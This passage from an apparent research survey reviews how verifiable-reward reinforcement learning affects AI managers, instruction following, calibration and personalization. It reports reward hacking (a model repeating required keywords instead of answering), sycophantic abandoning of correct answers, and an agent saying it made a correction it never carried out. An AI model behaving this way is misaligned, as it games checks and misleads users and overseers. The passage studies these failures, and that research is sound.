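*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji et al., 2026) gives 12 models the same fixed set of worker models and 41 projects to manage, which makes it easier to identify the better managers. The manager can read only text and open only some of the files, so it has to delegate. A program checks every result instead of a language-model judge.

The best manager, Claude Fable 5, completed 74.4% of the requests. GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% and GPT-5.4 completed 63.2%, though GPT-5.5 wrote scripts to coordinate several workers 48 times and GPT-5.4 only 13 times. The counts for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in Manager Agent Gym show an even larger difference in style, but the results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 show that such a difference needn't affect success. Each model ran through the projects only once, however, so small gaps in success may be noise.

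Xiong and colleagues include projects in which files change partway through, so a correct answer has to change too, but they don't measure preferences. In one case, the manager acknowledged a correction in conversation but never made it in the deliverable.

The same failure appears when the new information is a client's request. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 11 real projects in fields such as finance, law and interior design, with the help of 13 professionals. Each project has 6 to 21 subtasks that build on the model's earlier files, and almost two-thirds of the input files arrive after the project starts. Simulated clients and reviewers comment on the model's submissions. Of the seven systems tested, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score for the final package, at 65.0 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 63.7.

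In the interior design project, the client asked to replace a dressing table with a chest of drawers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recorded the request but kept the dressing table and its follow-up work in the final list of decisions. In a financial project, GLM 5.2 noted that a payment had been corrected but left the old amount in the table used for the calculations. In an audit, all seven systems met the criteria that dealt directly with the reviewer's comments, but only four passed the check for carrying the changes through to other files, and one passed the check for making them traceable across files.

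These models understood what the client or reviewer wanted, but they either didn't work out what else depended on it or didn't act on what they worked out. Preference adaptation and dependency tracking are therefore harder to separate than the results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 suggest. Training on linked problems could make a model better at carrying a client's change through a project, even if the reward had nothing to do with clients, but it wouldn't teach the model to ask clients what they want.

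A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also judged these projects. Experts agreed with it on 93% of 478 decisions, but Liu and colleagues tested this agreement only on GPT-5.6 Sol's work in three projects. All these benchmarks, like the comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, test only finished models.

### An experiment to isolate the effect of RLVR

Su and colleagues come closer, because they compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to solve problems by calling tools and delegating to other models. The prompt includes a user's preferences, such as searching local files instead of the internet to protect privacy. The reward for an attempt is

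$$R=\begin{cases}p_1m_1+p_2m_2+\dots+p_km_k & \text{if the attempt solves the task},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each $m_i$ measures one feature of the attempt, such as how often it used a particular tool, how little it cost or how quickly it finished. The measurement is rescaled relative to the other attempts in the batch. The weight $p_i$, between 0 and 1, is how much the user cares about that feature. The table gives the scores for following preferences on three benchmarks. FRAMES tests models on factual questions that need several searches.

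| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 25.3 | 43.2 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 46.7 | 68.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 34.6 | 62.3 | 70.3 |

After training, the small model followed preferences better than GPT-5. The test preferences were new but of the same kind as in training, and the scores came from a similar reward formula. The model's accuracy on the tasks also improved, rising from 30.6% to 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam with the same tools. Reinforcement learning can evidently teach a manager to follow stated preferences when the reward includes them. But the comparison doesn't include a version trained on outcomes alone, so it doesn't show how much ordinary RLVR would have achieved.

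A decisive experiment would start with several copies of one open model. One copy would get no further training. The others would train on the same workflows, with the same number of attempts and updates, and differ only in their reward:

- a random reward, as a control
- a reward for the outcome alone
- a reward for the outcome and the stakeholder's preferences

All the copies would then manage the same fixed workers on new projects, with the same limit on reasoning. Each project would run once for each of two stakeholders with conflicting preferences, for example one who wants the work done quickly and one who wants it done cheaply. If $S(a,b)$ is how well the work done for stakeholder $a$ suits stakeholder $b$, a suitable measure of adaptation is

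$$\frac{S(a,a)+S(b,b)-S(a,b)-S(b,a)}{2}.$$

If the work scores 0.7 for the intended stakeholder and 0.5 for the other one, the measure is the difference, 0.2. A manager that does the same work for everyone therefore scores zero on average, however good that work is. A general improvement that raises all four scores equally doesn't change the measure, a property that the preference alignment score in Manager Agent Gym lacks. Where possible, a program should do the scoring, for example by checking the budget and the delivery date.

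In some runs, the stakeholder would state their preferences at the start, and in others, they would reveal them only if the manager asked. In a third set, the preferences would change halfway through. Comparing the three sets would distinguish the ability to act on preferences from the ability to discover them and the ability to adjust when they change.

If Masters and colleagues are right, the copy trained on outcomes alone should achieve more goals than the copy trained on random rewards, but adapt no better. Adding preferences to the reward should improve adaptation. If training on outcomes alone also improved adaptation, their explanation would be wrong, and something else, such as the message penalty, would have to explain GPT-5's flat scores.

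The experiment would probably need more than 20 workflows. In Manager Agent Gym, GPT-5's constraint scores had a standard deviation of 0.14. With that much variation between workflows, the difference between two averages over 20 workflows has a standard error of about 0.04. That is almost as large as the possible effect of the message penalty. Comparing the copies workflow by workflow would reduce this error, because some projects are harder for every manager.

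## Following explicit instructions and admitting uncertainty

The simplest preferences to follow are those stated in the prompt, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, because the model doesn't have to infer them. A short program can also check whether a response follows them. But a verifier for mathematics normally checks only the final answer, so a correct solution that exceeds the word limit still earns the full reward.

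### Training on mathematics alone

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, measured what such training does to a model's compliance with instructions. Their benchmark, MathIF, adds one to three instructions to each of 420 mathematics problems. The instructions concern length, language and keywords, format, or the words that must open or close the response. If $c_i$ is 1 when a response follows instruction $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

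$$\text{hard accuracy}=c_1c_2\cdots c_n,\qquad \text{soft accuracy}=\frac{c_1+\dots+c_n}{n}.$$

A response that follows two of three instructions has a hard accuracy of 0 and a soft accuracy of 0.67.

Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 base models in three ways: supervised training alone, reinforcement learning alone, and supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The supervised training used 18,000 correct solutions, with long reasoning, from the larger model QwQ-32B. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for the right answer. The table gives hard accuracy.

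| Base model | Before training | Supervised | Supervised, then RL | RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 7.9% |

RL alone raised the four models' average mathematics scores by 6 to 15 points, but hard accuracy fell in all of them. The falls were 2, 23, 4 and 8 prompts out of 420, so only Qwen2.5-7B's fall of 23 is difficult to attribute to chance. These base models also followed few instructions before RL, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

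Supervised training lowered hard accuracy in every model in the table, and adding RL afterwards changed it by at most three prompts, so these results don't show that the reward caused the drop either. Learning to write long reasoning may matter more than whether the model learns it through supervised training or RL.

### Distance, attention and the missing reward

Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much distance between the instruction and the answer. To test this, they continued GRPO training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length, and varied only the maximum response length.

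| Maximum length in training | Hard accuracy | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

Every run used the same reward, but the model with the shortest limit followed all its instructions on 20 more prompts than the model with the longest. Repeating the instructions at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy from 43.8% to 59.3%, though correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The gain in hard accuracy fits the distance explanation, but repeating the instructions might help wherever the repetition appears.

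*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models' direct answers with their answers after a prompt to reason step by step, without training the models. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of the 14 models compared. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Reasoning helped models meet requirements such as valid JSON, but it hurt when they added text that broke a rule, such as English in a response that had to be entirely in another language.

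Li and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Let $a_{l,t,j}$ be the weight that layer $l$ gives to prompt token $j$ when the model generates token $t$, averaged over the layer's attention heads. If $C$ is the set of tokens that state the constraints and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of tokens in the answer, the layer's constraint attention is

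$$\beta_l=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|\,|C|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{A}}\sum_{j\in C}a_{l,t,j}.$$

Constraint attention was usually lower after reasoning. Some of that drop is automatic, because attention weights over the whole context sum to 1 and long reasoning takes up part of that total. But in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the drop was larger when reasoning made the response worse than when reasoning improved it. This is a correlation, so the weaker attention may not have caused the failures.

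Li and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance, which seems to contradict Fu and colleagues. Both findings may hold, because IFEval prompts probably need much less reasoning than competition mathematics, and the distance between the instruction and the answer may only matter over thousands of tokens.

The other proposed cause is that the reward doesn't depend on the instruction. Fu and colleagues trained on ordinary mathematics problems without instructions of this kind, so GRPO couldn't reinforce following them. Any loss of compliance must have been a side effect of learning to solve the problems. If this is the cause, adding instructions to the training prompts and rewarding compliance should help.

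### Rewarding compliance

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They first built a harder test, IFBench, because IFEval has only 25 kinds of constraint and many models had overfitted to them. IFBench has 300 prompts covering 58 new kinds of constraint, such as including two statements for every question in the response.

The researchers combined IFEval's constraints with 29 new ones that don't appear in IFBench. They put up to six constraints in each training prompt and rewarded the model for each one its response satisfied. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had not yet been through RLVR. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge the overall quality of responses.

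| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for constraints and quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The model became much better at following constraints, even ones it had not practised, but the overall quality of its responses fell. The check tested whether a response followed the instructions, but not whether it did the task. In one extreme case, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices and required certain keywords, and the model just repeated the keywords in bold.

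The last row shows a partial remedy. Let $V$ be the reward for constraints and $S$ the score from a reward model trained on human preferences. The combined reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7,\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0.\end{cases}$$

This restored most of the lost quality. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the model as only slightly worse at following instructions, but its gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to 4.5.

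In the same study, GRPO outperformed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse responses. With the same prompts, checks and starting model, GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7. GRPO's lead was small on IFBench, which tests unseen constraints, at 30.6 to 29.3.

Many instructions, such as a request to imitate an author's style, are too vague for a program to check. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a small reward model to judge responses to such instructions, without help from a stronger model. It added constraints to a prompt one at a time and collected a response at each stage. The response written after a constraint was added served as an example of following it, and the previous response as an example of breaking it.

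Ren and colleagues combined this reward model with rule-based checks and also rewarded correct answers to mathematics and science problems. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 61.7 to 71.7 on IFEval, while its average over six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks stayed at 52.0. However, its scores fell by 1.3 points on AIME 2024 and 2.7 on AIME 2025, so it may have become slightly worse at competition mathematics.

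### The trade-off in 2026

Studies from 2026 suggest that the overall trade-off is small and depends on the model. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, June 2026) tested Qwen3 and Hunyuan models with thinking switched on and off. With thinking on, the share of IFEval prompts followed fully fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points for the Qwen3 models, rose for three of the four Hunyuan models, and did not change for the fourth.

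These averages hide larger changes in opposite directions. Between 10% and 20% of Qwen3's results switched between pass and fail. Thinking raised scores by 5.3 points on constraints that need planning, such as counting across a whole response, but lowered them by 8.5 points on constraints that a single stray word or comma can break. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, this loss shrank to about 2 points, so much of it came from changes in answer length. He grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same pattern appeared in all four Hunyuan models.

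Switching thinking on and off tests the effect of reasoning, not of the training behind it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, come closer to isolating the effect of training. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model with GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Supervised training on mathematics caused broader losses. RLVR therefore does not necessarily reduce compliance with instructions.

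*The Instruction Gap* (2026) compared finished models and counted 660 violations for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, 812 for the earlier o4-mini and 1,061 for DeepSeek-R1. But some new frontier models still do poorly on IFBench, according to Ai2, which developed the benchmark.

Reasoning models still often fail to follow instructions about the reasoning itself. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) reports that open reasoning models comply in fewer than 25% of cases on ReasonIF, a benchmark for such instructions. A check on the final answer does not reward a model for following them. The paper's method corrects the first violation in the reasoning and trains the model on the result. This improved compliance and largely preserved other skills.

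### Why a 0-or-1 reward favours guessing

The usual reward also gives a model no reason to admit that it doesn't know. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and a wrong answer and an abstention both get 0, then a model that would answer correctly with probability $p$ gets an average reward of $p$ by guessing. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining whenever $p > 0$.

A penalty $\lambda$ for wrong answers changes this. Guessing then earns

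$$p-\lambda(1-p),$$

which is above zero only if $p>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and with a penalty of 3, more than 75%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two methods that use this reward. TruthRL sets the penalty to 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each of several penalties.

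Suppose a group of eight responses in a GRPO update contains one correct guess, three wrong guesses and four abstentions.

| Responses | Advantages with no penalty | Advantages with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One correct guess | +2.65 | +1.89 |
| Three wrong guesses | −0.38 each | −1.13 each |
| Four abstentions | −0.38 each | +0.38 each |
| Sum for guesses | +1.51 | −1.51 |
| Sum for abstentions | −1.51 | +1.51 |

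Without the penalty, training discourages abstaining as strongly as answering incorrectly. The penalty makes training favor abstaining over guessing overall, because only a quarter of the guesses are right.

It also creates a risk that the model will learn to abstain in all eight responses. Every reward is then 0, so the group gives no signal to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) warns that training can collapse this way.

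### Attempts and calibration

A model can also answer and say how likely it is to be right. It is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence. If bin $m$ contains $n_m$ answers with accuracy $a_m$ and average confidence $c_m$, then

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,|a_m-c_m|.$$

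Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets half of them right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.1=0.16$, where zero is a perfect score.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that RLVR tends to turn abstentions into confident errors. They compared models on factual questions, measuring accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) only on the questions that all the models in a family attempted. The number of these questions differs between families.

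| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| After supervised reasoning training | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| RL reasoning model | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| After supervised reasoning training | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| RL reasoning model | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
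| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Abstention did fall sharply, but in the Qwen models almost all of the drop was already present in the supervised versions. The RL versions are slightly better calibrated than the supervised ones. DeepSeek-R1 is both more accurate and better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, though its training also included demonstrations. The table is therefore better evidence against reasoning training in general than against verifiable rewards. "Not attempted" also covers any response without an extractable answer, so some apparent abstentions may be formatting failures.

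The wider literature is also divided. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cites one study in which supervised training followed by RLVR reduced false statements, and another in which RL often increased them even after supervised training.

### Training confidence separately

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner before-and-after test in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics, with thinking switched off. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. But expected calibration error (ECE) across five benchmarks fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose too.

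To separate the two effects, Ma and colleagues also report an error that counts only overconfident answers, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their formula this error can't exceed ECE, so they must have calculated it differently. When the model stated its confidence in words, the error instead fell from 0.426 to 0.363, so whether GRPO made the model more overconfident depends on how one measures confidence.

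Their method, DCPO, makes the model write a confidence score after its answer. The reasoning and answer tokens get an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence tokens get one based only on calibration. For a response with correctness $R$ in a group with average accuracy $\bar R$, the reward for a stated confidence $c$ is

$$-\big|\,c-\lambda\bar R-(1-\lambda)R\,\big|,$$

where $\lambda$ here sets the balance between the group's accuracy and the response's own result. If five of eight responses are correct and $\lambda=0.5$, the target is 0.81 for a correct response and 0.31 for a wrong one. The group's accuracy makes the target less noisy, and the individual result teaches the model to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

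RLCR, an earlier method, combines correctness and calibration in a single reward for the whole response. All the models in the table state their confidence in words.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Models trained with GRPO reached 60.4% accuracy when they didn't have to state a confidence, so DCPO improved calibration without a visible loss of accuracy. The ablation that removes the separation shows that keeping the two signals apart improves both accuracy and calibration.

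Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that the two goals conflict in an overconfident model, since making correct answers more likely raises confidence too. The ablation is the stronger argument, because the proof holds accuracy fixed when it calculates the calibration gradient, although the same update would raise accuracy and narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

A reliable confidence score lets a developer choose when the model should abstain, or put a question to the user, without training it again.

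### Unequal budgets and memorised tests

Tu and colleagues also warn that many published gains from RLVR are unreliable. Some comparisons give the trained model more attempts per problem than the baseline, or use different metrics for the two. When Tu and colleagues re-ran seven trained models under the same conditions, 8 of 14 published scores were too high and 6 were too low. The largest gap was for Open-RS3-1.5B, whose AIME 2024 score fell from 46.7% to 30.9%. Because they didn't re-run the starting models in this comparison, the results show how much scores depend on the set-up but not how much of each gain is real.

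The other problem is that a model may have seen the test during pre-training. Tu and colleagues gave models only the first 80% of each problem and checked whether they could reach the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58% of MATH-500 problems correctly but none from the newer AIME 2025. The AIME problems are also harder, which could explain part of the difference, but a Llama model answered only 2.8% of the MATH-500 problems correctly.

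Unequal budgets mainly undermine comparisons between scores from different publications. They don't affect Wu and colleagues' comparison of ProRL with its starting model, because both models had the same number of attempts. Memorised test questions weaken the evidence for Qwen models' mathematics gains on older benchmarks, including the MATH500 results in *R-HORIZON*. Differences between runs from the same starting model are more reliable than absolute scores, though training could still make a model better at recalling answers it has seen.

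Memorization affects the compliance scores in MathIF less, because remembering a solution doesn't help a model meet a newly added word limit. DCPO's calibration gain also persists on AIME 2025, where DCPO and GRPO both scored 28.3%, but DCPO had an expected calibration error of 0.130, compared with 0.593 for GRPO. That test has only 30 problems, so the equal accuracy is a rough result, but the difference in calibration is large.

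## Discovering and applying personal preferences

People state some preferences in the prompt, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, but leave many others unstated. Someone who asks about a diagnosis may want plain language and some reassurance without thinking to say so. Serving this person well takes three separate abilities: eliciting the preference, usually by asking; using it to write an answer that fits; and recognizing where it doesn't apply and withholding it there. If the same person later wants a letter to a specialist, for example, the letter should keep its medical terms.

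An outcome reward could affect discovering preferences and applying them differently. A clarifying question contains no final answer, so a mathematics verifier scores it as wrong. If two of the eight responses in a GRPO group ask a question and three of the other six are correct, the two questions' advantages sum to −1.55, and training discourages asking. The same verifier gives no direct credit for using a preference. A verifier for written instructions, such as the one in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments, rewards each constraint that a response satisfies and never rewards leaving one out. RLVR might therefore make models ask fewer questions and apply preferences too widely.

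### Asking before answering

In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) turned ten benchmarks of mathematics, logic, science and social reasoning into conversations with simulated users. They generated 100 personas, each with demographic details, personality traits and a level of expertise. They paired 100 problems from each benchmark with ten personas per problem, which gave 10,000 scenarios.

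In each scenario, only some attributes of an answer matter to the user, such as its jargon, analogies or empathy. The same persona can want technical terms when studying for an exam and plain words in an emergency. If $w_j$ is the weight of attribute $j$ and $g_j$ is a language model's grade from 1 to 5 for how well the answer suits the user on that attribute, the alignment score is

$$w_1g_1+w_2g_2+\dots+w_ng_n,$$

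where the weights sum to 1. Each model answers under three conditions:

- With no preferences, it sees only the problem.
- In discovery, the prompt tells it to find out the user's preferences in a conversation of at most five turns. The simulated user answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing.
- With full information, the prompt lists the preferences.

If $B$, $D$ and $F$ are the alignment scores under these conditions, in that order, the normalized score is

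$$100\times\frac{D-B}{F-B}.$$

This example uses invented grades.

| Condition | Jargon (weight 0.6) | Empathy (weight 0.4) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Discovery | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Full information | 4 | 5 | 4.4 |

The normalized score is $100\times(3.2-2.8)/(4.4-2.8)=25$. The model fixed the jargon but became less empathetic, so it closed only a quarter of the gap. If it had also left the jargon unchanged, its score would have been −50, below the 0 it would have received for making no attempt.

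Li and colleagues tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29.0%), the score averaged across conversations was negative, meaning that attempts to personalize suited users less well than a generic answer. Nine of these 61 averages were within two points of zero. Even the highest score, 40.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on AIME, was less than half of what the model achieved with full information.

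Large negative scores can overstate a drop in alignment, because the score's denominator is small when a model gains little from full information. This may partly explain o3's score of −50.4 on LogiQA, a logic benchmark. The preferences are also uncertain. When three annotators checked which attributes mattered in 20 scenarios, agreement with the majority was only 61.5%.

The models asked an average of 1.48 questions. Alignment was better in conversations with more questions (correlation 0.445), but this doesn't show that asking more would help. When Li and colleagues forced models to ask two, four or eight questions, more questions improved alignment in social reasoning but worsened it in mathematics and science.

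Personalizing also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems with no preferences, 61.8% with full information and 60.1% in discovery, so two-thirds of the loss occurred without any conversation. Accuracy fell by 12.1% on AIME but rose by 5.4% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

Li and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning on mathematics makes models rely on a few well-rewarded ways of reasoning, which fail when a user needs a different approach. They didn't test this by comparing a model before and after such training. A simpler explanation is that some preferences make a problem harder for anyone, as when a user wants a solution without calculus. The alignment scores don't clearly fit the conjecture either. The table averages the normalized scores of OpenAI's models over the ten benchmarks.

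| Model | Type | Average normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | reasoning | 20 |
| GPT-4o | chat | 13 |
| o1 | reasoning | 8 |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 4 |
| o3 | reasoning | −5 |
| GPT-4.1 | chat | −6 |
| o3-mini | reasoning | −9 |

The best and worst results both come from small reasoning models. The best model, o4-mini, had a positive score on every benchmark, which suggests that training for reasoning does not reliably damage elicitation.

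### Using a preference that is already known

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a description of a person, so the model doesn't need to ask about their preferences. The model then picks which of two answers to a question suits the person better, so guessing would score 50%. Nine human evaluators chose the correct answers, and Tao and colleagues dropped pairs on which the evaluators disagreed too much. Of the benchmark's 8,298 cases, 4,457 use questions based on the person's interests and circumstances, and the rest use general questions.

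| Model | Person-specific questions | General questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 82.4% | 79.9% |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 82.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 76.0% | 83.4% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.8% | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 75.1% | 82.1% | 78.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.0% | 82.0% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75.2% | 80.3% | 77.6% |

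The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini scored about the same as the chat models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. Tao and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't lead to better personalization. They also point out that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored below Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but it did so only on person-specific questions, by 1.2 points. The distilled model did better on general questions, and the two models' overall scores are almost equal.

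That comparison couldn't reveal the effect of RLVR even if the gap were larger. DeepSeek made the distilled model by supervised fine-tuning on text written by R1. The model was never rewarded for its own attempts, as it would be in RLVR. Distillation can pass on habits that R1 acquired through reinforcement learning, but also habits from R1's other training and from how the examples were selected. DeepSeek also started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, so the distilled model didn't go through the training that produced the Instruct model it is compared with.

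Choosing between finished answers is also easier than writing one. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and found that they often recalled a preference accurately but failed to act on it.

### Leaving a preference out

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) tests whether models ignore a user's preference when it doesn't suit the situation. It uses ten user profiles, each with about 150 facts and five preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis, bold text or a nickname. The model sees a whole profile and writes a formal message on the user's behalf, for example to a tax agent or a landlord, across 39 combinations of recipient and task. Bold text may help a tax agent find the important figures, but jokes would be out of place.

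Three annotators decided which preferences suited which messages, and Yoon and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three agreed. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then judged whether each message reflected each preference. The benchmark reports two rates:

$$\text{appropriate application}=\frac{\text{suitable preferences applied}}{\text{all suitable preferences}},$$

$$\text{misapplication}=\frac{\text{unsuitable preferences applied}}{\text{all unsuitable preferences}}.$$

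A model with good judgment would have a high first rate and a low second rate. The last two columns show the results with an added prompt instruction to include only appropriate preferences.

| Model | Appropriate application | Misapplication | Appropriate application, with reminder | Misapplication, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 85% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 85% | 41% |
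| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 85% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 87% | 22% |

Without the reminder, Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. In one failure, a loan application addressed the bank's loan officer as "Financial Wizard". Mistral 7B had the lowest misapplication rate, at 38%, but it also applied only 50% of the suitable preferences, so a low rate doesn't prove good judgment. Every model could list all of a user's preferences when asked, so the failures weren't caused by forgetting them.

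Yoon and colleagues also compared two models with and without reasoning. For Qwen3 235B, they used the separate Instruct and Thinking versions, and for K-EXAONE, they switched the reasoning mode off and on. Reasoning increased both appropriate application and misapplication of preferences in both models. The reasoning versions also scored higher on IFBench, the test of unfamiliar written constraints. In one reasoning trace, the model treated the user's preferences as a checklist, ticking off a sarcastic tone and a school-newsletter format.

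The result reversed when the prompt included the reminder, with the Thinking version of Qwen3 misapplying fewer preferences than the Instruct version and applying more of the suitable ones. This suggests that reasoning made the model follow its prompt more thoroughly, whichever prompt it was given. The default prompt included an instruction that the stored information "should be considered in how a response should be constructed", which encouraged some of the misapplication.

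Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLVR. K-EXAONE is a single trained model run in two modes, and the two Qwen3 versions may differ in more than reinforcement learning.

Memory systems can cause similar problems. In *OP-Bench* (2026), adding a memory system lowered models' scores for avoiding irrelevant, repetitive or sycophantic personalization by 26% to 61%.

### Evidence from checkpoints

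Together, the three benchmarks show that strong models often fail to discover preferences, have trouble choosing between similar answers for a known person, and apply stored preferences where they don't belong. Reasoning models aren't consistently better or worse at any of this. But none of the benchmarks isolates RLVR from other differences between models.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these differences by testing a single model, Olmo 3 7B, after each stage of its training. When the user objected to a correct answer to a factual question, the model gave up that answer in 12% of cases after supervised training and 32% after DPO. The rate remained stable through RLVR.

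Someone comparing only the supervised and final models could have attributed an effect of DPO to RLVR. In many of the DPO pairs, the better response came from Qwen3-32B and the worse one from Qwen3-0.6B, which yields to objections far less often than the larger model. After training on these pairs alone, the model yielded 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the better and worse responses, the rate fell to 0.6%.

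This test measures something close to withholding, because the model should resist the user's wish to hear that a fact is wrong. It provides little evidence about how well the model elicits or uses a legitimate preference. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of supervised training, DPO and GRPO, a design that could be adapted to study those abilities. The comparison helps separate the effect of each stage from what the model inherited from earlier ones.

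In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and tracked checkpoints during training. With supervised training, DPO and RLHF, the models became worse at answering from the other side, even when the prompt told them to. Most errors came from failing to recognize which answer matched the requested view, and only a small share came from refusals. Training the models only to recognize the matching answer restored much of the ability.

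None of these runs used RLVR. A mathematics verifier doesn't reward either side of a cultural disagreement, but it can reward one answer format over others. In four of five runs in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026), rewarding boxed answers made a model less likely to use a different format when asked.

### Putting the preference into the check

RLVR can improve how well models apply preferences when the verifier checks whether their answers fit those preferences. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, trained two small models to answer from a stated perspective. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model decides whether a value, such as the right to life, supports or opposes an action. In OpinionQA, it predicts the most common survey answer in a demographic group. The reward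 was 1 for the answer that fitted the perspective and 0 otherwise.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Supervised on answers | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Value Kaleidoscope | 62.4% | 77.1% | 81.1% |
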